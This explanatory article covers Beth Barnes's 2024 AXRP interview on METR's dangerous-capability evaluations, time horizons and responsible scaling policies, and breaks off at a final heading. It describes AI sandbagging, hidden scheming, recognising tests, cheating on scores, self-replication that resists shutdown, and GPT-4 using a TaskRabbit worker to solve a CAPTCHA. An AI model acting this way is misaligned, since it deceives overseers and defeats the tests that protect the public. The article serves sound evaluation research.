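# Beth Barnes's 2024 AXRP interview on ARC Evals, METR and AI evaluations

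## How did ARC Evals become METR, and what was it set up to watch for?

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether advanced AI systems could do serious harm. Most of its work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). She explained its methods and their limits at length in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, episode 34 of the podcast AXRP, published on 28 July 2024. On AXRP, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival.

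The two recorded the conversation some weeks earlier. Filan describes the secret non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign as news from the past month, and that story broke in May 2024. By "current models", Barnes means models of the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### From a project at ARC to an independent nonprofit

Barnes covers the organisation's history in a few sentences. She left OpenAI in summer 2022, went to ARC, and began working with its head, Paul Christiano, on what a good AI company should do. That work gradually became an organisation with its own name. Most of the remaining history here comes from METR's own posts and a magazine profile.

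In TIME's March 2024 profile, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes gives two reasons for leaving OpenAI after three years as a researcher there. She thought a neutral third party should be developing tests for dangerous AI. She had also been one of the company's more openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective pressing for safety from outside. According to METR's staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, her earlier work included forecasting the progress of deep learning with DeepMind's chief scientist and helping OpenAI develop safety targets.

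ARC was a small group that worked mainly on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Christiano had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. On its early website, ARC Evals described itself as a project run by Barnes and advised by Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The project was "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC. TIME reports that Barnes founded it alone, while Filan introduces her as a co-founder.

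According to *Updates*, METR's list of its posts, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC and become a standalone organisation. On 4 December it announced its new name, METR, and described the move as the end of an "incubation period". The team already worked apart from ARC's theorists, so the move seems to have changed its legal form more than its purpose. Christiano was a board member and technical adviser at METR but no longer has a role there.

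By March 2024 METR had 20 employees. On 26 April its president, Emma Abele, became executive director and Barnes became head of research, the post she held when she spoke to Filan. Barnes later took charge again. The careers charity 80,000 Hours introduced her as METR's founder and CEO in a 2025 interview, and she is still CEO today.

Barnes says METR's mission is to keep dangerous developments in AI from taking the world by surprise. Early on, ARC Evals said it wanted to assess the risks accurately, and it declined to argue for faster or slower AI progress. It was also considering safety standards that companies could adopt voluntarily, perhaps with certificates for those that met them. This thinking led to the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely and when it would stop until its protections improve. Such a policy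 requires a way to find out what a model can do, and METR assigned most of its staff to that work.

### What Barnes means by an evaluation

Machine learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is generally a set of questions with known answers, and its makers may have meant only to test a general ability such as reasoning. Barnes uses "evaluation" to mean a test procedure designed to show whether an AI model could cause a particular kind of harm. The design is based on a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause that harm. The procedure includes instructions for running the test properly. Testers first work on a practice set of tasks until they have fixed failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model on a second set and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

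METR turns a feared event into a usable test in several steps. Suppose the worry is that an AI system will try to obtain computers to run on. METR's researchers ask what this would involve, and one answer might be paying a criminal group for servers while a government tries to prevent it. They cannot let a model do that, so they look for a harmless, repeatable task that needs similar skills. The most realistic version might take a model weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so they then look for shorter, cheaper tasks that predict the result of the long one. These substitutions lose some realism, and Barnes wants testers to know how much.

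Barnes says she would be glad to measure only the one mental skill that holds models back, which would be far simpler, but nobody knows which skill it is. Researchers have repeatedly guessed wrong, building datasets around what they took to be the hard part of a problem, and models have mastered those datasets before they could do the real task. Tests that work on people can also mislead when given to models. Barnes says a medical exam is a decent guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model, whose strengths and weaknesses are different.

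METR's tests also require a model that can act, so testers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it take many steps and use tools such as a browser or command line. According to ARC Evals' website, the software prompted the model for its next action, carried the action out if it was safe and legal, returned the result and prompted it again. One sample task was to install the best available open-source language model on a server. If the agent sent an email, a researcher received it and replied as the recipient. Testers would ideally also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, so that a capable model does not fail merely because it has not practiced this kind of work.

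### Why autonomous replication came first

ARC Evals started with a single threat, which its website described as an AI that could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In August 2023, when the team published its pilot study of agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, the team added the capacity to adapt to unfamiliar challenges. *ARC Evals new report*, the post that announced the study, calls an AI agent's ability to do all this without human help "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA.

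Barnes arrives at ARA by asking what would be the easiest way for AI models to do something really destructive. A model that could invent advanced nanotechnology would be dangerous, but she wants to know what could go wrong earlier, before models far exceed human ability in any one field. She points out that terrorist groups and rogue states cannot cheaply recruit as many capable experts as they like, and she suspects that much of the world's safety may depend on this. An agent that can copy itself would remove that limit, even if each copy were no better than an ordinary professional. Its workforce would grow with the computing power it could buy or steal, and copies spread across many machines would be hard to shut down. A small group of reckless people could start the process, and after that the damage would no longer depend on how many people or how much money they had.

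A model may run only where its developer has put it, with limited resources and no way to keep notes or communicate with its other copies. Any damage it could do in that position would be easier with money, notes and contact with the copies. Dangerous agents that nobody can restrain should therefore appear before models that are dangerous even under restraint, so a test for ARA should give the earlier warning. Barnes presents ARA as the likely first point of danger, but she does not say that most of the risk lies there.

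ARC Evals also saw a use for negative results. It reasoned that a model that cannot keep itself running and spread is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which gave it a simple argument for safety that testers could check by experiment. Once a model can do both, its developer needs another argument, for instance that the model is under secure control or can be shown to be aligned.

The choice also had a practical reason: Barnes told TIME that testing for autonomy takes less specialised expertise than testing for biological risks. Governments and companies soon took up the idea. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, which included testing new models for the capacity to copy themselves. On a recruitment page, METR credited its own work with making such tests routine. In March 2024, Barnes and her team believed that no model on the market could replicate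 on its own, but she said it was hard to be confident this would stay true for five years.

### The turn to AI that speeds up AI research

By the time of the interview, METR had shifted its attention to AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning a model's ability to do the work of building better models. In May 2024 it advertised for engineers to build tests of this ability. *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, a forum version of the advertisement, explains that it is hard to put an upper limit on the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves. If AI took over AI engineering, dangerous new abilities might emerge much faster than anyone could prepare protections against them.

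Barnes says the tests measure whether a model can do what a research engineer at a top company does in a day or a few days. One example task is to cut the cost of running a model by as much as such an engineer could in a day. A model that succeeded at tasks like this might make every other danger arrive sooner. Theft of the model would also be more serious, since a thief with poor safeguards could use it to build more dangerous ones.

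Filan found it odd that METR seemed to be testing for an ability that did no harm in itself and worried people only because of what might follow. Barnes largely agreed. She said opinions on her team differed, but she was inclined to call AI R&D "a type error", a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. In her view, a threat model should describe how harm comes about, and faster research is not yet harm. She preferred to treat it as part of working out the buffer, the safety margin between the point that triggers an alarm and the point of real danger. She then partly withdrew the objection, calling it "a little bit pedantic", because greatly speeding up AI research would be frightening whatever one called it.

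Suppose a test finds that a model is far from being able to run a major cyberattack. That is reassuring if a much better model is a year away, but much less so if AI can help produce one in a month. Barnes thinks the main use of an AI R&D test is to help a company work out how early its other tests need to trigger a warning.

Barnes's second argument for watching this ability is that it could make evaluations unreliable. When testers report that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, they mean that they tried a number of ways to get it to help and failed. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning, is called elicitation, and a negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself, able to do the testers' job on its own, could try far more approaches than they did, check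 which ones worked and improve itself as it went. The testers' failure would then be weak evidence of what the model could eventually achieve. Barnes says evaluations stop being useful at this threshold, which she describes as a combination of ARA and AI research ability.

This argument is strong on what testers can know but weaker on what would happen next. A model might search through weapon designs very quickly, but someone or something still has to find out whether a design works, and in biology that normally requires slow laboratory experiments. Barnes says only that the model would validate its ideas "in some way". Even so, a company that relied on the old negative result would be counting on laboratory work to be slow, which its evaluation had never measured.

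METR has continued this work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) presented results on public models chosen for their relevance to AI R&D, and concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Barnes is a co-author.

### Why METR left biology and persuasion largely to others

Filan asked whether anyone should still test for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or persuade people of falsehoods. Barnes was emphatic that others should. Other organisations have the specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But she worried that specialists who know little about language models would ask a model a question once, get a poor answer and declare the model harmless. METR remained interested in what happens when the same model gets a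 computer, the right tools and time to experiment.

Persuasion is hard to test for a different reason. Experiments on human subjects are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot reset people and run the experiment again. Barnes also doubts that persuasion would be the first thing to go badly wrong. In 2024, each running copy of a model had no information about what the others were doing. To mount a political campaign, the copies would have to be extraordinarily persuasive in each separate conversation or coordinate without any contact. Barnes would change her mind if models passed one another messages in a form people cannot read.

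Filan suggested another advantage of concentrating on AI research. A good test needs people who understand the dangerous task and people who understand machine learning, and when the task is machine learning, the same people understand both. Barnes said she had not thought of that.

Barnes later raises an exception to her case for putting autonomy first. A specialised system like AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, might enable someone to make a much worse biological weapon than they could without it. Such a system would not need to plan, earn money or copy itself, so it could fail every ARA test and still be dangerous. She says METR is "just totally not covering that".

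## What can a dangerous-capability evaluation show, and what can it miss?

If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it can do that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may have been a poor substitute for the real danger, or the testers may not have got the model to do its best. Much of what Barnes told Filan about evaluations is about how far to trust a failure as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

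### What each simplification costs

Turning a threat model into a short, cheap test can go wrong at every step. Barnes says it is not always straightforward to work out what an AI system would have to do to cause the harm, and testers who overlook an easy route to that harm will test the wrong skills.

Turning an activity into a task loses more, because the task must be harmless and repeatable. For example, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a pilot study of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested part of this ability by asking agents to set up an open-source language model, GPT-J, on a rented server. The researchers supplied the account, so the agent did not have to earn the rent. It also did not have to keep the server running while someone tried to shut it down.

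Replacing one long task with many short ones saves money and reduces the effect of luck. But a short task gives mistakes little time to accumulate. Barnes suggests that a model might make errors faster than it can recover from them, and so never finish a long job even if it did well in the first hour.

Testers could go further and reduce a task to single decisions, asking only whether the model recognises the right next step. Such a test would be very easy to run, but a model may recognise the right step without being able to carry it out.

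Barnes also wanted someone to check whether tasks built for one threat measure something different from tasks built for another. If models' scores on both rise and fall together, the tests may mostly show whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other".

### Practice tasks and the GPT-4 pilot

Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until a model passes may be doing part of the thinking themselves. Keeping the practice tasks separate from the test tasks is meant to prevent this. In Filan's example of 50 worrying tasks, testers find the prompts and tools that work best on 10, then test the model on the other 40. Barnes considers it fair to use a prompt that helps with a wide range of tasks, because anyone could use it all the time, but hints for a single task need more care.

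Barnes says the 40 test tasks should ideally differ from the 10 practice tasks about as much as real-world tasks differ from the test tasks. If the whole collection is less varied than real-world tasks, testers may need to deliberately make the two sets less alike.

Barnes's team had no access to fine-tuning when it tested GPT-4 before its release, so the testers instead helped the model past weaknesses they expected developers to fix soon. GPT-4 struggled with websites, so a person acted as its browser, describing pages and following its instructions to click or type. The testers also reminded it of earlier instructions when it forgot them, and corrected it when it referred to text that was not there. Barnes says developers have since largely fixed that last problem.

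Testers gave this help to find out what would stop the model next. If every task fails at the browser, they learn nothing about the steps that come after it. GPT-4 kept failing at new obstacles, and Barnes concluded that it was very far from able to do the dangerous things. In concluding this, she assumed that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model sensibly and had not missed some very easy improvement.

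In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Filan recalled that the testers had hinted to the model that the worker might be useful, and Barnes broadly agreed. She said her team had thought the exchange was "cute" but had never considered it significant, and described it as "more just us messing around."

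The 2023 ARA paper was more systematic. Its four agents ran on two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, and each attempted 12 tasks. The easiest task was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was getting a student's university login by email. The student had agreed to take part. The researchers overrode the models' refusals because they were testing ability, not willingness.

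The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not overcome the difficulties that arose in complex tasks. In the login task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. They did not claim the same of the next generation of models, and they expected that fine-tuning even the existing models would produce substantially more competent agents.

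### Why a failed test sets no firm upper limit

In 2024 Barnes still could not rule out that someone would find a way to make GPT-4 far more capable. She suspected that people were using only a small part of what such models could do. But there was some evidence against a large, sudden gain. Her team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things that the testers had thought impossible, and progress was at the low end of the forecast. OpenAI kept improving the model with further training, but nobody found a single trick that made it far more capable.

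Barnes could imagine stronger evidence that a model is incapable of a dangerous task. Testers might collect key decisions from the task, such as whether to abandon a failing strategy, and fine-tune the model to classify them correctly. If it could not learn to, it would lack something the task clearly required. She doubted this would work in practice, because a model trained on a reasonably large dataset usually does about as well as people.

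The tasks can also be flawed. Barnes compares them to the trial exercises that employers set for job applicants. An engineer from Anthropic tried one of METR's AI research tasks, spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work, and scored nothing. Testers could easily conclude that a model with the same result was incompetent, though nobody would conclude that about the engineer. A task that works on a researcher's laptop may also become impossible in a data centre because a website mistakes the new machine for a bot.

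Chance also affects the results. A model may succeed because it has seen a similar problem before, or fail because it misread the instructions at the start. METR now runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a faulty task, which may fail in the same way every time.

Finding the faults requires people who can do the task, and for the hardest tasks that may mean a few top research engineers. The cost grows as models improve. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult test questions, had cost around $100,000. The post argues that every new test that can show what models cannot do will cost more than the last.

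### Could a model be hiding what it can do?

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. Barnes thinks models do this by default, in a loose sense. They give up on tasks they could finish, or stop to ask a question when there is no user to answer it. GPT-4 might also do worse on a sinister-looking task because it had learned to behave like a harmless assistant. She treats all of this as an elicitation problem. Deliberate sandbagging is more serious, because the model does badly so that people will trust it with more power.

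Barnes thought it implausible that the best public models of 2024 were scheming unseen, because they were not capable enough. Models reason much better when they write out their steps, where people can read them. To hide its scheming, a model would have to plot consistently within the computation that produces a single token (a word or part of one). That would require far more advanced reasoning than it could manage in writing. Models had also been improving gradually, and she did not believe either that the newest one had suddenly acquired this ability or that its weaker predecessors had been scheming too.

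This argument was good for the models of the time, but it weakens as models improve. It depends on a wide gap between what models can do and what scheming would require, and steady progress can close that gap without a sudden jump. Barnes herself expected deliberate sandbagging to become increasingly plausible. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the model's written reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised a test. A model would need to recognise tests to underperform only when watched, but recognising a test does not show that GPT-5 held back.

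Barnes's main safeguard against a model holding back on a task was to fine-tune it on examples of the task done well, after which it should begin to succeed. The model could keep failing only by resisting the training, which she thought was very difficult and probably a problem for much later. But if no person can do the task, testers have no examples to train on.

Even a perfect measure of ability would not show what a model is trying to do. For Barnes, an alignment evaluation measures how likely it is that a model is trying to do something bad. Developers will need one when they can no longer argue that a model would be harmless even if it tried its hardest to cause harm. She would start with basic checks, such as whether a model obviously cheats to get a higher score. Researchers could also make a model deceptive on purpose, then test whether it is still deceptive after a developer's normal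 training.

Barnes worried less about a model that fools everyone perfectly than about a collection of odd signs that look much like ordinary training faults. Developers might see these signs and still not know when to stop, because nobody had decided beforehand what should count as suspicious. METR now routinely looks for cheating in its tests. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

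### From a smooth scale to the time horizon

Barnes told Filan that the biggest obstacle to forecasting dangerous abilities was the lack of "a good y-axis". She wanted a scale on which each step meant the same thing, all the way up to the level that would cause alarm. Researchers could then plot models against time or computing power and see how quickly they were approaching that level. She mentioned one simple candidate, the time a person takes to do a task.

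In March 2025, METR published a scale of this kind, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which Barnes co-authored. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time human experts need. The study used 170 tasks, mostly from software work. One of the shortest, picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds, while making a financial program run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then tested 13 models released since 2019.

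For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the same procedure in words. The curve can take this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. b sets how sharply P falls as tasks get longer.

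Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b is 1. On a 15-minute task, t / h is 0.25, so P is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. On a four-hour task, t / h is 4, so P is 1 / 5, or 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. The length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. If the seven-month trend continued, then between late 2028 and early 2031 models would reach the same success rate on tasks that take a person a month of working time.

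The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take, not the time the model works, and the model does not have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. On some of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

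The time horizon only partly fulfils Barnes's wish, because it measures skill at software work and no point on it marks where danger begins. Equal increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the scale works better for today's models than for those of a few years ago.

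### When the models outgrew the tasks

Time horizons soon rose faster than the March 2025 trend. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, after joining METR, thought that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

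The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to show the limit of its ability. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had already added longer tasks in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from the update that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, or doubling in less than four months.

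The larger collection had about 230 tasks, and none took more than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the statistical method. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time.

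On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results on work that requires judgment. METR had added far longer tasks, for which it used estimates of how long humans would take, and more open-ended ones. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the March 2025 paper reported seven. Four months is closer to the faster growth since 2024.

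In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but automatic checking is much harder for work like choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so they tested models on the kind of work where training helps most.

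Models show a similar gap on research tasks from an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

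## What were responsible scaling policies expected to achieve?

An evaluation is of little use unless the developer has decided how to respond to the result. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company makes that decision before a bad result threatens an expensive project. On AXRP, Barnes traces the idea to late 2022, when she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk were asking what an AI company should commit to.

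### From a common standard to separate red lines

The group first considered safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Each company would have written its own and put it through some kind of review, but the plan didn't specify what the argument had to contain. The group then turned to a common standard that would set out which tests every company should run, when to run them, and which protections to add afterwards.

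The same rule would be much harder for some companies to meet than for others. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet a strict security rule fairly easily, but OpenAI had no such team. Smaller companies might find it easier to study a worrying capability in depth than to set up comprehensive monitoring. Nobody knew what mix of abilities future models would have, either. A standard that allowed for all this needed many conditions and exceptions. Barnes imagines one that demands something from category A, unless the company has B and C, except in the case of D. A simple standard had to be far stricter than most situations called for.

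ARC Evals therefore left each company to choose its own red lines, the test results at which it must stop or add specified protections. Barnes hoped that "general pressure and ratchet" would improve these red lines over time. She did not explain how, but "ratchet" implies that they would get stricter and not looser. Once a company had published a strong promise, critics could ask its rivals why theirs were weaker. The company would also find it embarrassing to retreat, though little else prevented it from doing so.

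Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023. Barnes says the company had developed some of the thinking independently, but that the emphasis on red lines came mostly from her team. By the time of the interview, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. Only about a tenth of METR worked on policy, mostly Chris Painter. This work included commenting on companies' plans and helping them overcome obstacles.

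### What ARC Evals wanted in a policy

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* is the fullest statement of the original hopes. The team posted it as ARC Evals a week after Anthropic's policy came out. It lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

For a model that might help people make biological weapons, the limit is the level of ability that the company's current safeguards could not handle. The protections needed beyond that limit are controls that stop users from getting such help and security that stops anyone from stealing the model. Evaluation means testing soon enough to catch the ability early. The response depends on which protection is missing. If the company cannot control users, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the model as well as it can and stop building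 models like it until its security improves. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the company is keeping its promises, and that the company cannot change them hastily or secretly.

ARC Evals wanted responsible scaling policies to win over people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who wanted a moratorium and someone who thought the worry premature could accept the same rule, because development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. But if the tests miss a dangerous ability, development will continue when both people agreed it should stop, and if they keep raising false alarms, it will stop for no reason. ARC Evals admitted that it might not manage to build tests that avoid both errors.

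The policies were also practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, and regulators could later adopt the methods that worked and hire the people who had used them. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own. On 26 October 2023, it edited the paragraph containing that warning because some readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. ARC Evals replied that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation "now or in the future" and that its own staff disagreed about pausing.

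ARC Evals itself also raised the objection that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed an exception that would let a company continue past its own limit if it believed that its rivals' progress made the risk unacceptable and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including pushing hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

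### How far from the danger to set the alarm

If a company waits until a model reaches the red line, it may have little time to respond. A buffer gives it more time, and Barnes describes two ways to choose one. The first is to define the red line and subtract a margin. The second is for testers to build the hardest test they can that a model would still clearly pass before becoming dangerous, and to treat a pass as the warning. That warning may come too early, but testers can switch to a harder test as they learn more.

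A buffer has to cover the possibility that a large training run will produce a model that crosses the capability threshold, which a company wants to know beforehand, preferably before it has committed the money. It also has to cover the possibility that someone will discover a better way to use an existing model. Barnes suggests building some margin into the test by giving the model hints, splitting the task into pieces or allowing it a very large amount of computing power. The buffer is then the gap between what the model can do with this help and what it can do alone. Researchers would still have to work out how much a hint improves performance compared with, say, a larger training run.

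Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that evaluations would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that by October 2024 its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The company replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates.

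Barnes uses made-up numbers to illustrate a different buffer, between the point where AI becomes very useful and the point where it can scheme against its developer despite monitoring and other constraints. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, a model needs 5 points to do a great deal of alignment research and 6 to carry out an elaborate scheme. Suppose also that the constraints lower its performance by 2 points compared with when people are trying to get the best from it. The model then needs a full ability of 8 to scheme under those constraints, which is 3 points above the level where it became useful.

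The calculation assumes that the constraints limit scheming more than research. If they reduced the model's ability by 2 points at both, the model would need an unconstrained ability of 7 to do useful research under them, and the buffer would shrink to one point. Barnes expects a difference because a model can do research openly, with tools and written reasoning, but would have to hide a scheme. The buffer therefore depends on developers continuing to monitor models and on the monitoring still working as models improve.

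Barnes thought researchers could use AI during this three-point buffer to help make the next, more capable models safe, so she saw less value in planning today for systems far beyond human ability.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2024 Barnes approved of Anthropic's policy, the one she knew best and had been most involved with. She thought it contained "pretty clear and hard commitments" to stop scaling under stated conditions. She had not read DeepMind's closely. OpenAI's seemed to her less clear about when the company would stop. As she remembered it, OpenAI promised to have good security but did not promise to halt if its security fell short. When Filan asked what single idea would most improve these policies, she chose a clear condition for stopping.

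Anthropic has since withdrawn the commitment she admired. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's earlier policy set out levels of capability, the protections each required and a commitment to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still repeated the pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

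Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to meeting the industry standard on its own.

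Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' protections before going on. If the race is close and even one rival is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

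ARC Evals allowed for a similar exception in 2023, and Anthropic has kept some of the openness that ARC Evals attached to it. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies continuing by pointing to its rivals' behaviour, it must publish that reasoning and get its board's explicit approval. But ARC Evals meant the exception for a company that had tried everything else, whereas Anthropic now starts from the position that it cannot promise to stop if its rivals do not.

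Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the new version of the policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic insider answered such criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post said that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding.

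The insider's reply may settle whether Anthropic broke its own rules, but it does not solve the problem with Barnes's plan, which depended on companies finding it hard to weaken a published promise. Anthropic, the first company to make one, weakened it after two and a half years and cited competitive pressure as a reason.

### A threshold reached, and no automatic stop

Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had reached the one for automated AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 ×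 9) at the doubled rate.

This is more exact than most red lines, but it has been hard to apply. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In an early November stock market filing, it said it might reach the threshold imminently. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company also disclosed that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

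On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, a day after judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Barnes had wanted companies to act on a forecast when a measurement would come too late, and Anthropic did make a forecast. But under its current policy, reaching this threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

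On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. He presents Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, which would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

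In the original RSP idea, a company asks whether its protections are good enough for a given level of AI ability. This largely leaves out the pace of development, so a company could pass each check and still move too fast for anyone to prepare for the next. Anthropic plans a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

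### More policies, and the first laws

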